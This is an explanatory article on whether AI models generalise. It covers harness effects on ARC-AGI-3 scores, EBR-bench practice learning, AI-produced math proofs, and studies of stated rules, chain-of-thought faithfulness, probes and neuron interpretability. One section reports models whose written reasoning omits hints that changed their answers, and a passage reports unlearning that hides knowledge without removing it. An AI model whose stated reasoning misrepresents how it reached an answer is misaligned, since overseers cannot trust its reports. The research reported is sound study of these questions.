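GPT-5.6 solved more than nine in ten of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but made little progress in the games. Four months later Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solved about eight in ten of the same puzzles and did even worse in the games. Skill at the static puzzles evidently doesn't carry over by itself, even to games the same organisation built from the same kind of coloured grid. Unlike the puzzles, the games require a player to explore and to remember what happened. Developers may also have trained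 more heavily on puzzles, which have been around longer.

Part of the jump between July and September, which looks like the sudden emergence of an ability, comes from a change in how ARC Prize runs the test.

### One model, two scores

The software around a model during a test is its harness, which decides what the model sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the same hidden games. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense a long conversation so that the model can keep using it. The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

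| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's weights were the same throughout, so most of its failures in the standard harness came from losing track of earlier work, not from an inability to work out the rules. Even with reasoning switched off, its score rose from 35% to 97%. That setting presumably left little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping the earlier conversation. Anyone who ran only the standard test would have badly underestimated the model.

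Both tests are reasonable. The standard harness runs every company's model the same way, and ARC Prize argues that a general system should perform well under it. But people remember their last move without writing it down, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with the human players. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

The 99.95% listed for GPT-6 almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter, while the launch models had to rely on what they wrote in their previous reply. The closest like-for-like comparison is therefore between 0.5% in March and 62.7% in September, which is still a large improvement.

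A harness can also supply some of the skill itself. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. It let a model run code to search its record of past moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game but stayed at 0% on a fifth. The harness wasn't built around either of these games, so the example shows patchy transfer, although the foundation concludes that such gains don't transfer to unseen games.

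Other teams raised scores without changing the models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness and 13% without it. They replayed any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the average. Even so, a model that did very poorly in July could evidently do most of the tasks when it had code and a memory, and GPT-6 needed only the memory.

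### Fewer moves than people

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once a model had grasped the rules, it usually needed about as few actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to explore far more than people even after they learned to win, which would have been a sign that they were trying everything until something worked. Luck cannot explain the results either, because the designers aimed to keep random play from winning any level more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some of the easy opening ones.

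Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with about $13 a game for the human players before bonuses.

In the standard harness, Astra developed a shorthand for its notes. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to mechanisms that it named by colour number. Other notes recorded the turn, the player's position and what it was carrying. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise. Nothing else survived from one turn to the next, so a plan that took several turns had to be in the notes, which makes them better evidence of how the model played than an explanation written afterwards.

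The foundation calls the results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system had met this definition. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of actions, which few other problems have.

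### Numbers instead of pictures

People play ARC-AGI-3 by looking at coloured squares, but models receive the games as text in which each square is a number from 0 to 15, according to ARC Prize's game documentation. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* specifies that the model replies with the name of an action or a pair of coordinates. A black screen with one red square would arrive as 4,096 numbers, all the same except one.

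A model can therefore play without using its image encoder. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness with the grid written out as text and no screenshots. A harness can also turn the numbers back into a picture. ARC Prize describes one winning competition entry that gives the model both the numbers and the picture, and its makers credit some of their gains to this.

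A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore no evidence that a model can interpret images. To find a vertical line in the text, the model has to detect the same number at the same position in successive rows, which takes spatial reasoning but no vision. So poor vision does not explain the low scores in March. The text format also helps explain how GPT-6.2 can get 100% on unfamiliar games while leading models still misread simple pictures.

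### Learning a board game by practice

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a model masters a game it plays once. EBR-bench, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether a model improves by playing the same game repeatedly. In the game, Earthborne Rangers, a player builds a deck of cards and explores a wilderness. It is older than the models, but few people play it. It also involves almost no spatial reasoning, so weak vision is unlikely to hold a model back.

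Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* sets out the method. The model gets the rulebook and plays the opening part of the game ten times, taking notes as it goes. The first eight playthroughs are practice. Its score is the better of the last two, out of 21 objectives. In a separate run, the model plays only twice and both count. Then

learning score = best of two after eight practice games − best of two with no practice

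This is a clever way to control for prior knowledge. If a model's training data included a strategy guide, the guide would raise both scores, and most of its effect would cancel out.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported no sign of learning in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, even over 30 playthroughs. Much of their trouble came from one rule. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so careless play uses up time. An expert takes about 0.6 damage per round and random play takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and did not improve. They also kept choosing similar decks, though the best deck may be worth twice as many points as the worst. A page of expert advice gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

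This changed within months. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. More recently, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved nearly as much over ten playthroughs as people did.

The comparison with people is rough. Only 13 people completed the experiment, and Epoch AI measured their progress from their first two games to their last two. The participants knew that the first two would not count, while the models in the two-game run were trying for their best score. If people held back at the start, their measured improvement is too large, and the gap between them and the models is smaller than it appears. Epoch AI reviewed the recordings and saw no one treating the early games as unimportant.

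According to an October update summarised on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, a strategy its testers had not anticipated. The best human player had relied on the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players bypass much of the planning that the test is meant to measure. Astra's discovery was legitimate, but it may not show learning from practice, since a model might spot such a card just by reading the card list carefully.

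Scores here also depend on the harness software, which condenses a conversation when it gets too long. In August, Epoch AI found that condensing it earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Those changes equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most models gained from eight practice games. An outside audit by Generality Labs also criticised the note-taking setup, under which models let contradictions pile up, and concluded that the test probably understates how well models can learn. Epoch AI largely accepts this, but regards keeping good notes as part of the skill.

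### Problems nobody had solved

An old problem has no answer for a model to memorise if nobody has solved it. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem that one of its internal Claude models had produced. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving vectors that respect addition and scaling. A matrix is an example. With complex numbers, every matrix *T* has at least one eigenvector, a non-zero vector *v* with

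Tv = λv

for some number λ. The matrix stretches or turns *v* but keeps it on the same line, so that line is an invariant subspace: *T* maps everything in it to somewhere in it.

A Hilbert space can have infinitely many dimensions. The standard example contains every endless list of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. Here an operator may have no eigenvectors. Take the one that shifts a list to the right:

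(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

It keeps no line in place, but it does have an invariant subspace, namely all the lists that begin with zero. The question was whether every bounded operator, meaning one that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor, must have a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. ("Closed" means that the subspace contains the limit of any converging sequence inside it.)

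For an operator T to be a counterexample, sums of multiples of *v*, T*v*, T²*v* and so on must come arbitrarily close to every vector in the space, whichever non-zero vector *v* is chosen. Otherwise, these vectors would produce a smaller invariant subspace. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built such operators on other infinite-dimensional spaces, which lack the Hilbert space's notion of angle. Claude built one on a Hilbert space, so the answer to the question is no. Claude's paper is five pages long, as Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, while Enflo's was about a hundred.

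Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three proof checkers accepted the proof in an independent rerun. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. Removing the word "closed" makes the claim false, and when the auditors removed it, the proof no longer passed.

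Checking a theorem's statement matters because a program can confirm only the version it is given. About 38 of the 290 computer-checked files accompanying OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem their paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

Claude cannot have recalled this proof, because no proof existed. In 2023, Enflo and another mathematician, Charles Neville, had even each posted a paper arguing the opposite, that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. But the proof's ingredients, constructions from the 1980s, had been in print for decades. Anthropic acknowledges a similar reliance on published work in a different result, on how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function must lie on a certain line. Claude raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2% by combining several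 recent papers with one from 2000. Human mathematicians also build on published work, so this doesn't make the result less original. But such a proof is evidence that the model can combine and extend what it learned, not that it can reason without it.

A problem that people call open may also have been solved without anyone noticing. Novaknown reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers, so a model could have recalled them. An overlooked answer is much less plausible for a famous problem, such as this one or the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes how an Anthropic mathematician used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to that conjecture in July 2026.

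As with other demonstrations, outsiders rarely learn how many problems a model failed to solve. Researchers could measure a success rate by training a model only on text from before, say, 1985 and asking it for Read's counterexample and many other results that mathematicians found later. They would know all the answers and could count the failures. However, they would have to keep later writing out of the training data, and they would have much less text to train on.

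### How new is a new task?

Every new task contains something familiar. The games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, which appear many times in any large model's training data. The designers could compare their games with one another and with games they knew about, but not with the tested models' training data, which the companies keep secret.

Those companies may also have trained their models for this kind of test, since a developer could generate thousands of small games without instructions and train a model to explore them. ARC Prize wants its official scores to reflect systems that nobody has specially prepared, but it has no way to check. A model trained like that would still have to work out the hidden games for itself, so its skill would be real but not emergent. The hidden games could also leak, because testing a commercial model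 means sending them to its maker's servers. Outsiders cannot look for signs of a leak in particular games because ARC Prize publishes only overall scores for the hidden sets, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* points out.

A model's performance on one kind of new task is weak evidence of how it will perform on other kinds. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and is one of the first models to learn Earthborne Rangers from practice, but it was far from reliable on Google DeepMind's simple questions, many of them about pictures.

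## Evidence about how the answer was reached

A model can't recall the answer to a new task, but it can still solve the task by a method that fails on other new tasks. To learn which method the model used, researchers can prompt it to state the rule it used, or examine and alter its activations while it works.

### Asking for the rule

Each ConceptARC puzzle tests one simple idea, such as "above and below". Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave its 480 test grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to supply the output grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle was built on, an unintended rule fits the examples by some other pattern, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. For comparison,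 they had answers and rules from people in an earlier study.

In one puzzle, the answer is whichever colour is in the middle of a line. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer. In another puzzle, about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by its density, meaning the number of visible squares divided by the area of the box around them. A partly covered shape has fewer visible squares, so the rule works unless the shape on top is sparse.

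When the models received the grids as text and could run Python code, about 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The figure for people is less certain because the researchers could not classify the rules behind another 19% of people's right answers. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. If they were unintended or incorrect as often as the classified rules, it would be 9%.

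The comparison also favours people because they saw coloured pictures, while the models saw a number for each colour and could find patterns in the numbers. Nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would find such patterns too. Beger and colleagues accept this, and say they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction.

With pictures, the models' accuracy collapsed, but their rules held up better. The figures for text rules below follow from the published breakdown.

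| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Picture: right grid | Picture: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Accuracy therefore overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule when the grids were given as text, and understated it for all three models when they were given as pictures. With text, Claude found the intended rule as often as o3 did, but its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower, and many of its failures came from applying the rule incorrectly.

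When given pictures, the models often misjudged the size of the grid. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could measure the picture with image-processing code.

A stated rule is useful evidence only if it relates to the answer. The researchers found that the rule described the model's own grid in more than 90% of cases, including wrong grids. This shows that the rule and the grid are consistent, but a model could also produce the grid first and then a rule to fit it. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves a particular puzzle, although the overall proportions were stable.

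### Stating a rule and failing to use it

A model can also state the right rule and then break it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this after the Potemkin villages, which were fake settlements. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then wrote lines that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that they did not.

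Their argument concerns what exams can show. Let *f* be someone's interpretation of a concept, a function that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let *f*\* be the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions *S*, called a keystone set, such that for any interpretation a person might hold,

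if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It can then answer every question in *S* correctly even though its interpretation, *f*, differs from the correct one, *f*\*. In that case, a perfect score doesn't show that the model understands the concept, even though it would for a person.

To measure this, the researchers used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and seven models from 2024 and early 2025. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. For recognising examples, the reported rate is 0.55, but this is double the actual error rate, so that guessing scores 1. The models really got about 27%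 wrong. (The conference version prints 0.44 as the overall rate, but its own seven rows average 0.55.)

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling and to the lack of a human comparison. Its corrected table mistakenly halves the rates for producing and editing examples as well, which the researchers had not doubled. The missing comparison is a more serious problem. Students do memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition alone is doubtful evidence of understanding, and nobody knows how people would have scored on these tasks. The reply still accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalised badly.

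*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* also describes a test that needs no human comparison. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, only 1%. But when models had to write related questions, answer them and grade the answers, even o3-mini gave an unexpected grade about a third of the time.

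### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) combined the ConceptARC and Potemkin approaches to test five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the models had to give the usual answer and also do five extra tasks: write the rule as a program, sort valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual format but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles made by the team, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

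Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time. The researchers therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Giving each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving the same test five times exposed one in 20.2%. Using different tests does expose more failures, but most of them look like ordinary unreliability that repeating one test would also have revealed.

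*PotARCin* also reports that models contradict their own correct programs. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. This low figure follows almost entirely from the definitions. If a program captures the rule perfectly, any wrong answer must disagree with it, so the figure would be zero. Each wrong answer from a model with a correct program is a real inconsistency. The important number is how often this happens, which the 21.1% does not measure.

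### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Reasoning models write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text sometimes records how the model reached the answer. But a model learns from text full of explanations, so it can also produce a plausible explanation for an answer it reached in another way.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by deliberately influencing that answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints pointing to wrong options in multiple-choice questions. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints often changed the models' answers, but the models frequently did not mention them in their reasoning. This is good evidence that the stated reasoning was incomplete, because the researchers knew what had changed the answers.

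The steps can also be wrong while the answer is right. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to every question about prime numbers. It could write that the two smallest primes are 6 and 5 and still be right when the correct answer is "yes". The paper also describes restoration errors, where a model makes a mistake in its written steps and later continues as if it had not made it.

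Other researchers change a model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several such experiments. In a 2024 study from New York University, strings of dots could replace readable steps. Each dot gives the model another round of computation, and the useful computation happens in activations that can't be read from the text. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal task did not get worse. Another 2025 study found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had very little effect on their answers to math questions.

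That last result also means that 40% to 70% of the steps had some effect, so written reasoning shouldn't be dismissed altogether, especially when a problem is too long to solve without notes. But models can increasingly solve problems without it. For example, with a suitable harness, GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games almost as well when its reasoning was switched off.

Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", in which the extra text makes a model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training. Sébastien Bubeck, now at OpenAI, rejects this kind of criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple's well-known negative results came from a training quirk and that models since GPT-5.5 do not have the problem. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning. Much of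 the published evidence comes from smaller open models, which may behave differently.

### Reading activations with a probe

If the text is unreliable, researchers can look inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from the activations. To find out whether a vision-language model has registered that a dog has five legs, they would:

1. Collect pictures of dogs with four and five legs, and label each one.
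2. Give the model every picture with the same question, and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers *h*.
3. Train the probe on most of the pictures, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Test the probe on the remaining pictures.

The usual probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(five legs) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

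For example, a model might have only two activations, 2 and −1. If the probe has learned weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and *b* = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of five legs is 82%.

Suppose the probe is right 95% of the time, even on pictures where the model answers "four". The model's image encoder must then have captured the extra leg, so poor vision would be an unlikely explanation. Such a result could separate miscounting from reliance on the prior, which the answers alone can do only partly.

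A probe's success would not show that the model uses the information when it answers, because activations contain much that has no effect on the answer. The probe may also pick up something that is only correlated with the label. If an image generator added every fifth leg, for example, the probe could detect traces of editing instead of the number of legs. A complicated probe might do the counting itself, so researchers usually prefer simple ones, although a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

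### Changing activations

Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing its activations and observing the output, which they call an intervention. They can set a component's output to zero, add a chosen pattern to the activations, or copy activations from one run of the model into another. Che and colleagues copied activations to look for the attention heads that count black dots.

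Suppose run A has five dots and run B has four. The researchers copy one head's output from A into B, and measure the effect as

effect = (p_changed − p_B) / (p_A − p_B)

where *p* is the probability of answering "five". If this is 0.80 in run A, 0.10 in run B and 0.31 after the change, the effect is 0.21/0.70, or 30%. Copying that one head moved the model 30% of the way to the other answer.

Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than a probe, but it can also mislead. Setting a component to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs normally, which can damage abilities that don't depend on that component. Other components may also take over, making an important one look useless. A copied activation may make the model output "five" without changing its count of the dots. A good check would be to ask the model whether the number of dots is odd or even. If the copied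 activation carries the count, that answer should change too.

### Neurons for a picture and a word

Some evidence comes from single neurons, units whose activation is one number. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, that responded to the same subject in very different forms. One responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, and to pictures of spiders and of the written word "spider".

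A neuron that responds to both a photograph of something and its written name can't be detecting a simple visual pattern, because the two have almost no pixels in common. The neuron is emergent in the sense that it is an internal feature that formed during training without anyone designing it. There is an obvious reason for it to form, since captions in the training data often name what is in the picture, and some pictures contain the same word as text.

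The same feature causes mistakes. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. It had linked the word with the device so closely that the label could outweigh the apple's appearance. The test is also a kind of intervention, on the picture instead of the activations. It shows that CLIP's response to writing affects its answers.

Researchers long doubted that they could understand a whole network this way, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an older image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own represents several unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional models to separate the concepts.

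In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread this evidence. He attributes the confusing neurons mainly to flaws in that older model's design and to weak tools for studying it. In a model with a better design but the same size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He calls his argument a working hypothesis. According to a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), he estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

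Two other studies broadly support him. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to his essay, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adds "John" in two contexts that look unrelated, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper.

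Researchers may understand each neuron in a large model and still find a whole ability hard to explain, because there are far too many neurons to follow. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

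Examining neurons can also reveal abilities that a test misses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester who saw only the low scores would have concluded that the models no longer had it.

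### Can a probe detect an ungrounded answer?

Vision-language models sometimes describe pictures they were not given. When there is a picture, it is much harder to tell whether an answer came from it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to determine this from the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

They ran each question with and without its picture. If the two answers matched and had similar wording, they labelled the answer given with the picture as a mirage. If the model said it could not answer without the picture, they labelled the answer given with the picture as grounded. They left out unclear cases. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, and looked for questions where one wording gave a mirage and another did not. Training on such pairs prevents a probe from succeeding just by recognising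 the picture or the topic.

The table compares a simple probe with a text classifier given only the words of the answers. The last column is for a probe given the difference between the activations with and without the picture. Guessing gives 50% for each pair of labels.

| Model | Test | Simple probe | Words only | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
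| | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The simple probe always beat the text classifier, but by only one to three points on some tests. The strong results in the last column are less informative than they look, because the researchers defined the labels partly by whether the model said it couldn't answer without the picture. The difference probe uses activations from the run without the picture, so it can probably detect the refusal itself.

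The simple probe's labels can also be wrong. A model that counts the legs of an ordinary dog gives the same answer it would guess without the picture, so the method could label that answer a mirage even though the model used the picture. Altered pictures would give better labels.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In a textual-bias mirage, the model works out the answer from the wording and ignores the picture. In a spurious-image mirage, it invents the content of a picture and behaves as if it had the picture. Removing clues from the questions would help with textual bias but not with invented pictures.

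Their evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions give little away. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages needed the picture, against 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the text of a question helps:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, these averages mean that the question typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable on MMMU-Pro and about a third less probable on VQA-RAD. Some of the gain on MMMU-Pro may come from the list of options, which shows what an answer should look like.

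This fits the proposal but does not confirm it. VQA-RAD also differs from the other tests in having short questions about a single field, which could make its mirages easier to detect. If mixing the two kinds had made the probes less accurate, training them only on questions that need the picture should have helped, but it did not. The researchers describe the two kinds as a hypothesis and have not tested it with interventions.

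### Organised inside, unreliable outside

A model can have well-organised activations and still perform badly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) tested open models on 1,600 new puzzles covering the 16 ConceptARC concepts. A program made each puzzle by combining a layout, a selector that determines which objects to change, and an action such as recolouring or moving them. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test inputs.

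The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs for 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.2%. If its successes had been independent, it would have solved all ten for about 1%, so it must have mastered some puzzles and been unreliable on others. The puzzles were mostly fair, since the models together solved all ten inputs for 69% of them.

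The researchers then recorded the model's activations after it had processed the three examples. To reduce chance variation, they averaged over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. They measured how often two puzzles with the same label were closer together than two with different labels, where chance would give 50%. At layer 39, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles with the same action, 64.5% for the same concept, 62.5% for the same layout and 57.7% for the same selector. Puzzles that involved moving objects, for instance, tended to be close together even when they looked different and belonged to different concepts.

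Similar-looking grids do not seem to explain this. When the team compared only puzzles whose grids had similar sizes, colours and amounts of change, the figure for actions fell by less than two points, to 71.6%. The same measurement on the visual features alone gave 60%.

The activations separated actions clearly, and one possible explanation for the unreliable answers is that the action is only part of the rule. A rule also has a selector, which specifies the objects to act on, and the activations separated selectors only slightly better than chance. A model could easily identify recolouring as the action but recolour the wrong objects.

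The model could also work out the whole rule but make a mistake in the output. If it copied each square of a 200-square grid correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get 82% of grids completely right, but all ten of a puzzle's grids right for only about 14% of puzzles. Beger and colleagues found a pattern like this in the original ConceptARC. Given the puzzles as text, o3 scored 80% on counting puzzles, which often need a small output, while people scored 61%. On puzzles that required cleaning up a grid and reproducing the rest, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%.

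Alternatively, the model may not use this organisation at all. Mondorf and colleagues say their evidence is correlational. They also trained a model with 18 million parameters on the puzzles' examples. It separated actions better than Qwen3.5-27B, at 86.2%, but solved all ten inputs for only 2% of puzzles, so good internal organisation is evidently not enough. When the team gave the small model 24 examples per puzzle instead of three, it solved all ten inputs for 58.3% of puzzles.

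To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the model a recolouring puzzle, shift its activations towards the cluster for moving objects, and see whether it starts to move the objects.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for something between memorisation and a general method, because a model could either store the answer to every sum or add digit by digit and carry. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the language models they studied did neither. They used interventions to find the neurons responsible, then looked at when each one was active. Many followed a narrow rule, such as responding when a number or the answer lay in a certain range, or when the answer left a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each neuron made some answers more probable, and together they usually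 made the right answer the most probable.

In a simplified example, one group of neurons might favour answers to 36 + 59 between 88 and 97, while another might favour answers ending in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so only 95 fits both. Finding the last digit requires only 100 combinations, one for each pair of digits, while storing every sum of two numbers below 100 would take 10,000 entries. The model can therefore answer sums it has never seen. But if its size estimate is too far off, it will answer 85 or 105, an error that somebody who carries correctly would not make.

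About the clearest case of a model's stated method differing from its real one comes from 2025, when researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the one. It had learned this usual explanation from text but had learned to add in a different way.

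A different 2025 study, by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, found a more orderly method, in which language models represented numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. To add 6 and 9, adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or 5, the last digit of 15. The models also represented a number's overall size. These findings may describe the same process at different levels, since neurons that respond to a range or a last digit could be doing so based on the size and circle representations.

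The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that models may be building huge "bags of heuristics", or problem-solving shortcuts, instead of more efficient mental models (quoted in an article on the website of NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado). On familiar problems, a large enough collection of shortcuts can be hard to tell from a general method. The difference should show on unfamiliar problems, such as those with longer numbers or unusual formats, where none of the shortcuts apply.

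### The limits of looking inside

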